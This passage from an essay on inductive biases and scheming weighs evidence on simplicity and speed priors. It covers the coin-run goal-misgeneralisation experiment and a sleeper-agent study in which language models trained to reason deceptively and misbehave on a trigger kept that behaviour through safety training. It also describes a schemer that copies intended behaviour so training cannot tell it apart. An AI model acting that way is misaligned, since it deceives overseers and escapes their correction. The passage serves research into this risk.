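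But the translation models in Hubinger's example differed in the width of their internal representations, and extra width adds operations without adding sequential steps. *Musings on the Speed Prior* accepts that the evidence doesn't count against a penalty on depth, because networks with a wide range of width-to-depth ratios perform about equally well. The smallest network that fits also has the fewest weights, which is one way of being simple, so the experiment can't separate a bias towards simple functions from a bias towards fast ones. Better generalisation also doesn't show a stronger preference for short programs, unless we already assume that such a preference makes networks generalise.

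More direct evidence is mixed. Larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple number sequences higher probabilities, as the suggestion predicts. In *Neural Redshift*, however, width did not affect the complexity of random networks. The larger language model that Csordás and colleagues examined seemed to spread similar work over more layers, whereas Hubinger's account would predict slower procedures.

### Experiments on goals

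Nearly all the experiments on simplicity and speed concern functions from inputs to outputs. Langosco and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing goals, in an experiment cited by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay. They trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this. A vast number of strange goals would still have fitted the new training data, so the result counts against treating all goals as equally likely.

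The coin experiment is much weaker evidence about scheming. "Collect the coin" and "go right" are goals only in the sense that they summarise what the agent does, and the agent had no understanding of its training. Training with the coin in other places corrects the agent because the two goals then lead to different behaviour. A schemer would also go to the moved coin, whatever it wanted, so the extra examples would not distinguish it from a model with the intended goal.

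Hubinger's team trained language models to write out deceptive reasoning and to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, then tested whether safety training would remove the deception. It disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. Because the researchers had put the deceptive reasoning there themselves, the experiment does not show that training would select it over an honest alternative. The result is evidence against assuming that training will remove such reasoning just because it requires extra computation, at least once a large model has learned to reason this way.
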